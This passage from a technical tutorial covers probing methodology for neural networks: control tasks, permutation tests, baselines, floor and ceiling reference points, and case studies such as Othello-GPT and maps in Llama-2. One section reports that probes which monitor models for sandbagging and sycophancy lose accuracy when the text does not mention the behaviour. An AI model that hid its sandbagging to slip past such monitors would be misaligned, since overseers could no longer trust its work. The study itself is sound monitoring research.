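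A fixed label per word is a poor control for properties such as bracket depth or Jerpelea's hidden directions, which can change from token to token but often have the same value for several tokens in a row. Shuffling the real labels over all tokens instead makes the control too easy to beat, because it destroys the similarity between neighbouring labels.

Shuffling the labels one by one hides leakage. In the coin-flip example, where activations only identify the sequence, a row split gave an R² of 0.96. After this shuffle, every sequence has a mixture of +1 and −1, so knowing the sequence no longer helps predict the label, and the control R² is about 0. The leak then looks like a genuine signal. If we instead shuffle the labels between whole sequences, each sequence gets a single new label and the control R² is again 0.96, which exposes the leak.

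Shuffling single labels also underestimates how large a chance correlation can be. Suppose that a label and an unrelated direction in the activations both change slowly, with a correlation of 0.95 between one token and the next that decays geometrically with distance. If a and b are these two correlations and n is the number of tokens, the chance correlation between label and direction has a variance of roughly

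(1/n) · (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

For 1,000 tokens, this gives a standard deviation of 0.14. Shuffling the labels individually would make b zero and reduce the standard deviation to 0.03, so a coincidental correlation of 0.14 would seem to be more than four standard deviations from zero.

*Refit the Probe* avoids this by moving whole label trajectories between sequences. Its networks read sequences of symbols and track one of three properties: whether the number of ones so far is odd (parity), how many brackets are open, or how a series of swaps and rotations has rearranged three objects. For each task, network type and layer, *Refit the Probe* trains a control probe on ten shuffles across three training seeds.

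| Property | Accuracy expected from position alone | Average control accuracy | Best real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50.0% | 49.8–50.2% | 99.97–100% |
| Bracket depth | 24.2% | 24.2–24.3% | 100% |
| Arrangement | 17.7% | 17.5–17.9% | 93.8% in the transformer, close to 100% in other networks |

There are eleven possible depths, but guessing can be right far more often than one time in eleven because depth depends on position. The first token, for instance, always has depth 1. Swapping whole trajectories preserves this pattern, so the control shows how much of the score could come from position.

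The study split its data by sequence, and a test sequence is connected to its borrowed labels only through position, so these controls had to score near the position baseline. The results therefore confirm the baseline and the absence of leakage, but they do not measure how much the probes could memorise.

If the data is a single long text, there are no other trajectories to take labels from, but the researcher can shift all the labels by a random number of tokens and wrap the end around to the beginning. This circular shift keeps neighbouring labels together except at the join, but pairs them with the wrong activations. The shift must be long enough for the labels to have changed. For a label with a 1 in 20 chance of switching at each token, that means at least 60 tokens in either direction, so a text of 10,000 tokens allows only about 170 clearly different shifts.

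Circular shifts can fail in other ways. If a label repeats at regular intervals, some shifts line it up with itself. If a label rises steadily through the text, wrapping it around breaks the trend, and any activation that drifts over time will match the real labels better than the shifted ones. Bracket strings have a similar problem because shifting would separate depth from position, so swapping trajectories is the better control for them.

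### What a permutation test leaves out

Repeating a control many times turns it into a permutation test. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Ridge regression makes these tests fast. When λ and the folds are fixed, the held-out predictions equal a fixed matrix times the labels, so each shuffle takes one multiplication. Braun reports 2.4 seconds for 2,000 shuffles after 6.5 seconds of preparation, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for refitting the probe for each shuffle.

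Such a permutation test includes the variation from fitting the probe, which a bootstrap with a fixed probe omits. In Braun's simulations without any real effect, bootstrapping the test items gave false positives in up to 8.7% of cases at a nominal 5% level, compared with 2.0 to 2.5% for the permutation test.

A permutation test includes variation only from the steps it repeats. Braun trained a probe to distinguish suspect benchmark questions from reference questions that the model had not seen. The two sets might also differ as text, so Braun split part of the reference set in two, measured how well a probe could separate the halves, and subtracted the result as a baseline. The permutation test kept this baseline fixed, although a different split would have given a different baseline.

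Braun then recalculated the baseline with eight random seeds in each of four tests on models that had been deliberately trained on benchmark questions. The baseline's standard deviation across seeds was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores. At a ratio of 1.31, including both sources of variation makes the null distribution about 1.65 times as wide. The p-value of the one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. That result was already suspicious because it came from a model trained on the questions seven times, while a model trained on them fifty times gave no significant result.

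The same mistake is possible with simpler probes. A researcher who uses the real labels to choose λ or the best of 48 layers should redo that selection with each shuffled set of labels.

### Description length

Measuring selectivity requires a control task in addition to the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a score for the real task that also reflects how hard the labels were to learn.

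Imagine that two people have the same activations, but only one has the labels and has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because predictable labels are cheaper to send. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, or 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the cost of learning it has to count as well. The online code does this in steps:

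1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K categories.
2. Both people train the same probe on that block.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels remain.

If block i ends at label tᵢ and there are S blocks, the total code length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1), for i from 1 to S − 1

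where pᵢ is the probability given by a probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov end the first block after 0.1% of the data and roughly double the total each time.

Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels are split into blocks that end at 125, 250, 500 and 1,000, and a probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 once it has trained on the first block. The code length is 125 + 875 × 0.152, or about 258 bits. With a different representation, the probe might give each label a probability of 0.5 until it has trained on 500 labels, and 0.9 after that. The code length is then 500 + 500 × 0.152, or about 576 bits. Both probes are equally accurate in the end, but the property is much harder to learn from the second representation.

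Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with the larger MLP. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real code length | Control code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

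On static embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, presumably because a word determines its random label but not always its part of speech. Encoding the random labels still took about 1.7 times as many bits. Across ten probe settings for this layer, accuracy was higher on the control than on the real task in eight, but the control had the longer code in all ten. The order of the two contextual layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their order by code length did not.

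A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results. It also removes units the probe does not need. For the first contextual layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for part of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task.

Code length does not replace the control task, however. For part of speech, it ranks ELMo's first contextual layer higher, whereas selectivity ranks the second higher. If word identity makes the labels easy to learn, the code gets shorter even if the network has computed nothing about grammar.

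For a ridge probe with a numerical target, computing code length also requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. Plotting R² against the number of training documents gives much of the same information. With either method, the blocks should consist of whole documents.

### Should a probe be simple?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should always choose the best-performing probe, however complex. They think probing should measure the mutual information between activations and labels, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the labels. An imperfect probe misses some of that information, so the best probe gives the closest estimate. They also reject the distinction between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning the task, because in their view a probe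 can only learn the task by using information in the representation.

This argument is sound for that aim, but the aim is not very useful, since activations cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this. They also accept that simple probes may show whether a network stores information in a form that is easy to use, though they point out that "easy" lacked a good definition. A ridge probe at least makes the question specific, because it tests what a penalised linear function can read from the activations.

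They also object to control tasks in particular. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label of every familiar word and guesses the most common label for the rest. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing ones that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. Control labels also differ from real ones because a word's control label never changes, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Pimentel and colleagues also dismiss the example of names ending in -s, because the MLP made fewer errors overall.

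The objection to maximising selectivity is convincing, but it is less convincing against using the control to interpret a score. A probe that memorises a list of nouns from its training labels has learned something about language, but that is not evidence that the *network* groups nouns together.

A more serious limitation is that control accuracy measures a probe's capacity to memorise rather than how much it relies on memorisation. Rosa and colleagues' MLP on contextual activations, for example, was almost as accurate on unseen words as on seen ones, so a flexible probe can evidently have a large capacity to memorise and still depend on it very little. Comparing accuracy on seen and unseen words tests for reliance on memorisation more directly than selectivity does.

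Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They split the probe's average loss, measured as cross-entropy, into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty about the labels T before seeing the activations R, I(T; R) is the mutual information between them, and KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A low loss can therefore reflect an informative representation or a well-trained probe. But KL is never negative, so if the activations contain no information about the labels, no probe's expected loss on new data can fall below H(T), the loss from guessing by label frequency. Even in a control task, the activations identify the word, and the probe supplies its label.

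Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that selectivity is nearly equivalent to the alternative proposed by Pimentel and colleagues, which keeps the real labels but replaces the activations with something less informative, such as a random vector for each word. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's task the labels depend on the activations, because the activation identifies the word and the word determines the label. If they were independent, no probe could beat chance, yet the linear probe reached 71.2%.

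Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments also provide weak support. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings for a multilingual version of BERT by each criterion. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations this low mean that the ranking depends heavily on both the criterion and the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy.

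Later work mostly reports how simple a probe is rather than requiring it to be simple. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that small probes have the practical advantage of needing less labelled data. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends plotting accuracy against complexity and keeping only the probes that no other probe beats on both. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) measures complexity as the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's parameters, so that different kinds of probe can share one plot. For ridge regression, the effective degrees of freedom are a natural measure of complexity. Varying λ gives one curve for the real labels and another for the control labels, and the gap between the curves shows whether extra flexibility helps the probe predict the property or only memorise.

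## What the input alone already predicts

A probe can pass all the checks described so far and still show nothing about the network. Suppose most of the positive reviews in a dataset contain the word "excellent". A ridge probe for sentiment would do well on new reviews, but so would a regression on word counts, which doesn't use the network. A researcher therefore has to measure how well the text alone predicts sentiment before attributing the probe's score to the network.

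### The information was there from the start

As mentioned earlier, activations cannot contain more information about a property than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues derive this from the data-processing inequality, according to which processing data never adds information. For a property T, a sentence S and any function f,

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

where I is the mutual information. A network's activations are a function of the sentence, so they hold at most as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, they also hold at least as much, because one could in principle look up the sentence from its activations. The two amounts are then equal. Exact ties between vectors of hundreds of numbers are so unlikely that this condition is easy to accept.

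The same proof covers an untrained network with random weights, as long as it maps different sentences to different activations. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a good representation from a useless one. Pimentel and colleagues also consider how much more information an activation carries about a word's grammatical label than the word alone does. With perfect probes, this difference would measure a property of the language rather than the network, namely how much the rest of the sentence matters for the label.

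For eleven languages, Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more information about a label the activations of a multilingual version of BERT contain than the word alone. They used static fastText embeddings to represent the word alone, and for each estimate they trained 50 MLPs and kept the best. In theory the difference is never negative, but with these imperfect probes it came out negative for part of speech in six of the eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the label remained with BERT, and only 0.23 with fastText. The researchers attribute the negative results to limited training data, which makes it hard for a probe to learn to recover the word from a contextual activation. The estimates therefore partly reflect how easy the information was to extract.

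### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define usable information by how easily it can be extracted. Their motivating example is an encrypted message, which contains the same information about the sender's plans as the plain text but can't be used without the key. Decrypting the message makes the plans far easier to predict, even though it adds no mutual information.

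The definition starts by fixing a family V of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear functions. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X, written H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average of −log p(Y) that any predictor in V achieves from X. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that X brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information. The earlier layer that stores two yes-or-no facts as +1 or −1 fully determines whether the facts agree, but none of that information is linearly usable. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, all of it becomes linearly usable. A linear probe can show that the network has done this kind of computation on its input.

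R² fits the same definition. Suppose a linear predictor outputs a normal distribution with mean ŷ and variance ½. Then −log p(y) is the squared error (y − ŷ)² plus a constant. Without any input, the best prediction is the mean of Y, and its expected squared error is the variance of Y. Subtracting gives

I_V(X → Y) = Var(Y) − (mean squared error) = Var(Y) · R²

The R² of the best linear predictor is the linearly usable information as a share of the variance. A ridge probe estimates this R² from limited data.

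### What the network adds to a baseline

The simple inputs also contain usable information, so we have to measure the network's contribution against theirs. The usual method trains one probe on the representation and another on a baseline, such as static embeddings, then subtracts the baseline's score from the representation's. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that this penalises a representation for leaving out information the baseline already provides.

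Suppose every token is a noun or a verb, and 90% of tokens have the tag that their word usually has. A layer encodes only the exceptions, with +1 for an unexpected noun, −1 for an unexpected verb and 0 for everything else. A probe on static embeddings is right 90% of the time. A probe on the layer alone is right on the exceptions and at chance on the other 90% of tokens, so its accuracy is 10% + 45%, or 55%. Subtracting one accuracy from the other makes the layer look 35 points worse than the embeddings, even though it holds exactly the information they lack.

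Conditional probing gives the second probe both inputs:

conditional gain = score(baseline and representation together) − score(baseline)

In the example, the baseline and the activations together reach 100%, a gain of 10 points. For a ridge probe, the gain is the increase in R² from adding the activations to the baseline's columns. Adding hundreds of columns to a small dataset can lower the held-out score, so a slightly negative gain is usually noise. Penalizing the two groups of columns separately, as in banded ridge regression, makes such a drop less likely.

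Hewitt and colleagues used the method to test whether ELMo's second layer really represents part of speech less well than its first, a question that selectivity had left open. By subtraction, the first layer led by 0.04 bits (0.20 against 0.16). With static embeddings included in both probes, it led by only 0.02 (0.22 against 0.20). Much of the information the second layer loses is therefore available from the word alone. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve contextual layers, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the information that static embeddings lack lasted into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning barely changed the trend across layers.

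### Choosing a baseline

The weakest baseline always predicts the most common category, or the mean if the target is a number. Its score can show that the dataset is unbalanced, but it doesn't measure anything about the text.

Word counts are the next step up, and can be extended with n-grams (short runs of words or characters) and other surface features. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its authorship probes with regressions on character n-grams, word n-grams and 14 surface statistics, including text length and punctuation. It adds a fourth baseline that uses the average of the text's static embeddings. The probes and all four baselines use the same cross-validation scheme. Without matching splits, a difference between probe and baseline could come from the split instead of the network.

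Static embeddings from a trained network often predict better than counts because similar words have similar vectors. What a probe learns about "dog" then also helps with "puppy", even if "puppy" never occurred in the probe's training data. Static embeddings still contain no information about how the words in a sentence combine.

An untrained network with the same architecture also combines words, but it hasn't learned how to combine them. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared an untrained recurrent network with trained ones. Recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time. The probes, MLPs with 1,000 hidden units, predicted parts of speech and "supertags", 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives accuracy in percent for the better of the two contextual layers.

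| Predictor | Part of speech, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% of data | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained network | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Bidirectional language model | 96.9 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

With all the probing data, the untrained network was only about 3 points behind the language model on part of speech and 8 behind on supertags. With 1% of the data, it did worse than a list of each word's most frequent tag. On part of speech, the language model's static embeddings scored below the untrained network with all the data (90.6%) but far above it with 1% (89.7%). The order of the baselines therefore depends on the size of the probing dataset. With only a few hundred labelled sentences, an untrained network is easy to beat, so beating it shows little.

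### Why random networks score above chance

Random weights preserve most of the information in the input. If an untrained layer only multiplied each embedding by a random square matrix, a linear probe could undo the multiplication, because such a matrix is almost always invertible. Words with similar embeddings would also stay roughly similar. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which searches the raw dimensions of language models for readable features, gives this as the reason its method had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.68 on three untrained models. The trained versions had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.84.

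An untrained network also mixes neighbouring words into each token's activation. Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to identify nearby words from a single activation, and these worked better on the untrained network than on any trained one. They explain the table by proposing that a probe with plenty of data can learn which tags go with which combinations of words, whereas with little data, most combinations in the test set are new to it. The trained networks' advantage in tagging therefore cannot come from neighbouring words being easier to identify.

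Finally, the nonlinear steps in a random network can make new properties linearly readable. Take two facts a and b, each +1 or −1, and two units that compute max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b). Their outputs sum to 2 when the facts agree and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe can read agreement from these units, though it could not from a and b directly. Random weights can also work, because almost any unit with random weights responds a little to agreement, and a linear probe can combine several such units to isolate it. Engineers have long used this in "reservoir computing", where they fix a random network and train only the readout.

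*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. Similarly, a simple probe on a BERT with fully random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. The paper recommends using networks with random weights as the null hypothesis in a significance test. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. For large models, randomising the weights of just one block instead takes less compute and tests what that block's training contributed.

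### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even a well-chosen baseline leaves half of the scale undefined. An R² of 0.6 against a baseline of 0.4 is a modest result if 1.0 is achievable, and an excellent one if nothing could score above 0.62. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each score between two reference points. The floor is the best R² achievable from a declared set of simple inputs O, and the ceiling is the best achievable from everything the network was given, I:

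floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance left in the target T once O is known. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and a probe is judged by how much of it the score covers:

share recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 0 means the simple inputs would have predicted as well as the activations, and a share of 1 means the activations predict as well as the full input could. A probe can score below the floor, despite its name, and the share is then negative. The data-processing inequality implies that no probe can beat the true ceiling, except by luck on a finite test set.

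Garg tested the idea on meta-analysis, where both points can be calculated exactly. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect, such as a drug's. Each study i reports a result and a sampling variance σᵢ², which is large when the study is small. The true effect also varies from study to study by an unknown amount, the heterogeneity τ². The ideal weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so anyone combining the studies has to estimate τ² from the spread of their results.

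Garg trained small transformers to estimate the overall effect from up to 32 studies, then probed them for the logarithm of the total weight. The floor uses the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling uses the variances and the results. After training, Garg moved the networks to data in which sampling noise was much larger relative to heterogeneity. These are the figures for the largest network:

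| | Usual data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

R² fell from 0.64 on the usual data to 0.40 on the shifted data because the shifted data's noisy results contain little information about τ². This lowered the best possible score from 0.82 to 0.47, so the fall in R² is not evidence that the representation broke down on unfamiliar data. The probe's share of the possible improvement over the baseline was (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01), or 0.78, on the usual data and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09), or 0.82, on the shifted data. That difference is smaller than the variation of 0.06 to 0.08 between training runs.

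Conditional probing would not have revealed this. The gain from adding activations to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which again suggests that the representation became half as good, but dividing the gain by the headroom removes the fall.

However, the network's predictions got worse. Its squared error rose twelvefold, from about 1.03 to 2.1 times the error of an ideal estimator that knows τ². Some of the increase relative to the ideal estimator was unavoidable because τ² was harder to infer from the shifted data, but the network may also have made poorer use of the information in its activations. The share recovered cannot distinguish between these explanations.

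Headroom shrinks when the floor rises or the ceiling falls. The floor rises if the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity, because the simple inputs then predict the target almost perfectly. The ceiling falls if the evidence contains little information about the hidden quantity. Both happened in the meta-analysis, but the ceiling fell much more than the floor rose.

Accounting for the floor can also make very different scores nearly equivalent. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how thoroughly each cell was measured. The probe's R² was 0.81 in one dataset and 0.57 in another, with a ceiling of 0.97 in both. Measurement depth alone gave 0.60 in the first dataset and 0.13 in the second, so the probe recovered 57% and 52% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

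### Othello: a floor made of moves

Garg then computed floors for several published probes of language models, including probes of Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, and took the results as evidence that the network had learned a model of the board.

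The moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling is exactly 1. For the floor, Garg used three increasingly detailed summaries of the moves, none of which simulates a flip. The most detailed summary records which player placed the disc on each square and how long ago, which gives the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. Garg used 1,000 random games, split by game, and scored the probes by accuracy instead of R².

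| Information in the floor | Floor accuracy | Share recovered: black/white, linear probe | Share recovered: black/white, nonlinear probe | Share recovered: mine/theirs, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| The same, plus the last four moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| The same, plus who placed each disc and when | 0.80–0.81 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

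The linear probe for black and white had an accuracy of 0.74. That is above the 0.46 from always answering "empty", but below the floor of 0.80 from remembering who placed each disc. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 0.73, so the linear probe may hardly have distinguished black discs from white ones.

The board is still linearly readable with the labels "mine" and "theirs", which take the point of view of the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues introduced these labels in 2023. With them, Garg's linear probe had an accuracy of 0.99 on the same network and recovered 92% of the headroom above the richest floor. That floor contains everything except flips, so the activations must reflect the flips too.

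The relabelling works because a disc's colour depends on both who owns the disc and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m · t = +1, and a linear probe cannot compute this product from m and t. Information that is linearly readable under one choice of labels may therefore not be linearly readable under another, so a probe may score below the floor simply because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

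### Truth: a floor that has to transfer

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent whether a statement is true along a single direction. They used simple statements on one subject at a time, such as city locations, translations of Spanish words or the sizes of numbers. Garg's floor is a classifier trained on the words and n-grams of the statements, without a language model.

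On most of the datasets, wording did little to predict the label. For cities, the floor was 0.46, with chance at 0.50. But for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the floors were 0.99 and 0.97. N-grams can distinguish the number before "than" from the number after it, so the classifier presumably weighted each number by its size. A probe trained and tested on those datasets can therefore show almost nothing that the text alone doesn't already predict.

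Testing a probe on a different subject from the one it was trained on is a better test, because wording cues rarely transfer. A text-only baseline trained on both number datasets scored at chance (0.49) on Spanish translations, where the published probes reached 0.97. A text-only baseline trained on statements about cities and their negations also scored at chance (0.50) on negated translations, where the probes reached 0.96 and 0.99 on two model sizes. These results are strong evidence that the activations contain information about truth that the wording does not provide.

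Accuracy was poor on other transfers. When Garg trained the floor on "larger than" and tested it on "smaller than", its accuracy was 0.00, because the same pair of numbers has the opposite label. The published probes reached 0.07 on the smaller model and 0.55 on the larger one. From cities to negated cities, they reached 0.75 and 0.37 respectively, with a floor of 0.35. Garg does not calculate a share recovered for these transfers, since a floor far below chance shows only that the cue was reversed. The results suggest that some of the probes had also learned a cue that reverses. A floor is therefore most informative when the researcher computes it for the same transfer as the probe.

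### User attributes: almost no headroom

In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes had accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that the model represents its user. Garg trained an n-gram classifier on the text of the same conversations, and its accuracies were between 0.92 and 0.98. For each attribute, the probe's accuracy was within the 95% interval of the classifier's.

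The floors are this high because two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself, wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute was in the text by design. The floors were nearly the same (0.91 to 0.98) when the classifier used only the user's side of the conversation. For three of the four attributes, Garg could also train the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and test it on those written by Llama-2-Chat. The floor then fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so part of the cue was the writing model's style.

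The floors are too high for this dataset to show whether Llama-2-Chat represents its user. The share recovered is of little help because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, so small differences in accuracy produce large changes in the share. For education, the probe's accuracy was about one percentage point below the floor, which gave a share of −24%. When the headroom is this small, it is better to compare the probe's accuracy with the floor directly.

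### Changing the text

Researchers can also remove the revealing parts of the text instead of calculating how much the text reveals. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, did this with probes that monitor language models for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. In these datasets, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning often mentions the behaviour. Filtering out such passages lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

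The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. The AUC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is practically chance, compared with 0.89. These models differ from the original ones in more than their text, so this comparison isolates the effect of the text less well than filtering does. Both results suggest that probes do worse when the text doesn't mention the behaviour. This is a serious problem for a monitor, because someone reading the text could catch a model that mentions its sandbagging, so the probe is most needed when the text doesn't mention it.

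Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested probes on misleading text instead. Their probes predict what a request to a language model requires, such as whether the model has to look something up. One of their 220 test questions states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a live inventory search, but the answer is in the question. On these questions, probes on four language models beat the best baseline by 20 to 24 percentage points. The baselines included a classifier on the output of a separate sentence-embedding network, which is much stronger than word counts. The questions were designed to mislead any method that relies on wording, so the size of the gap is little guide to performance on ordinary requests, but it does show that the probes were using more than surface cues.

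### How the reference points go wrong

The share of the headroom that a probe recovers depends on the floor, which depends on what the researcher counts as simple. With the same activations and accuracy, the nonlinear Othello probe recovered 72%, 68% or 45% of the headroom, depending on the floor. All three figures are correct, but only the last excludes credit for remembering who placed each disc. Adding rough guesses of the flips to the input summary would lower it again. Garg recommends declaring the floor before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several nested floors when no single choice is obvious.

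Errors in estimating the floor and ceiling usually inflate the share recovered. Suppose a probe has an R² of 0.6, the true floor is 0.4 and the true ceiling is 0.8. The share recovered is then 0.2/0.4, or 50%. If a weak baseline model puts the floor at 0.2, the share becomes 0.4/0.6, or 67%. If the floor is correct but the ceiling is estimated at 0.7, the share becomes 0.2/0.3, again 67%. For most published probes, nobody can estimate the ceiling, because doing so would require a system that extracts everything the text implies. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 in these cases, which can only lower a positive share. In the example, it would lower the share to 33%.

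The reference points also depend on the type of model used to estimate them. The meta-analysis table uses exact reference points and the best of several kinds of probe. When Garg used ridge regression for everything, the ceiling on the usual data was 0.63 instead of 0.82, and the share recovered was 95% instead of 78%. So a linear probe recovered from the activations nearly everything a linear model could get from a prepared summary of the studies, but clearly less than an ideal reader could have inferred. Comparing a ridge probe with a linear floor shows whether the network made the property easier to read than it was in the simple inputs, while a more flexible floor shows whether those inputs alone would have been enough. In Othello, the linear floor for black and white was 0.76 and the flexible one 0.80, and the linear probe fell short of both.

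The data-processing inequality is also a problem for floors made from text. N-gram counts usually identify a short statement uniquely, so in principle they contain all the information in the statement, and the true floor would equal the ceiling. In these cases, Garg estimates how much a classifier can learn from the n-grams with the probe's training data. This floor measures usable information, and it can rise as the dataset grows. The same network could therefore recover a smaller share of the headroom if there were ten times as many labelled statements.

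## A worked case: maps and dates in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used ridge probes to look for a literal map of the world inside a language model. They gave the Llama-2 models tens of thousands of place names and predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. With the largest model, R² on held-out names was 0.91. They released their data, so other researchers could later compare that score with the scores of predictions made from spelling, word statistics and country labels.

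Earlier studies had already found some geographic information in text and in language models. A 2012 study, mentioned by Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth from word co-occurrences in *The Lord of the Rings*. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed earlier language models for real cities and countries and found only limited geographic information. The scores for Llama-2 were much higher.

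### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places and three of things with dates, using the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines. They ran each name through the network and saved the activation of its last token at every layer, so a name with several tokens, such as "Canary Islands", gives one row of data per layer. They chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training names. The table gives test R² for the layer 60% of the way through the network.

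| Dataset | Names | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Each name has only one row, so there are no neighbouring tokens to separate, but names can still be related. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all works by the same creator, and all buildings in the same New York complex, on one side of the split. About a quarter of the world place names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not simply read the state's token. The network still processes "Iowa" first and can carry that information to the last token.

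R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the coordinates before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name clearly lowered R². Larger models scored higher. Godey and colleagues found the same trend in many other model families, and could recover a rough world map even from very small models.

Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more weights to fit. Godey and colleagues tried to control for this by joining each activation to a copy of itself, which slightly lowered the scores. But a copy gives ridge regression no new functions to fit and only has the same effect as halving λ. Elan Barenholtz ran a better check in *World Properties without World Models*, reducing Llama-2-7B's activations to 300 principal components. R² for latitude fell only from 0.88 to 0.86.

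### What the spelling gives away

Names contain clues to places and dates. "Iowa's Dallas County" includes its state, and many New York names include a borough or a street number. Garg measured how well such clues predict coordinates or dates, using only counts of the two- to four-character runs in each name. The resulting scores, or spelling floors, use the same names and splits as the published probes. The shares of headroom assume a ceiling of 1.

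| Dataset | Spelling floor (R²) | Share recovered, Llama-2-7B | Share recovered, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
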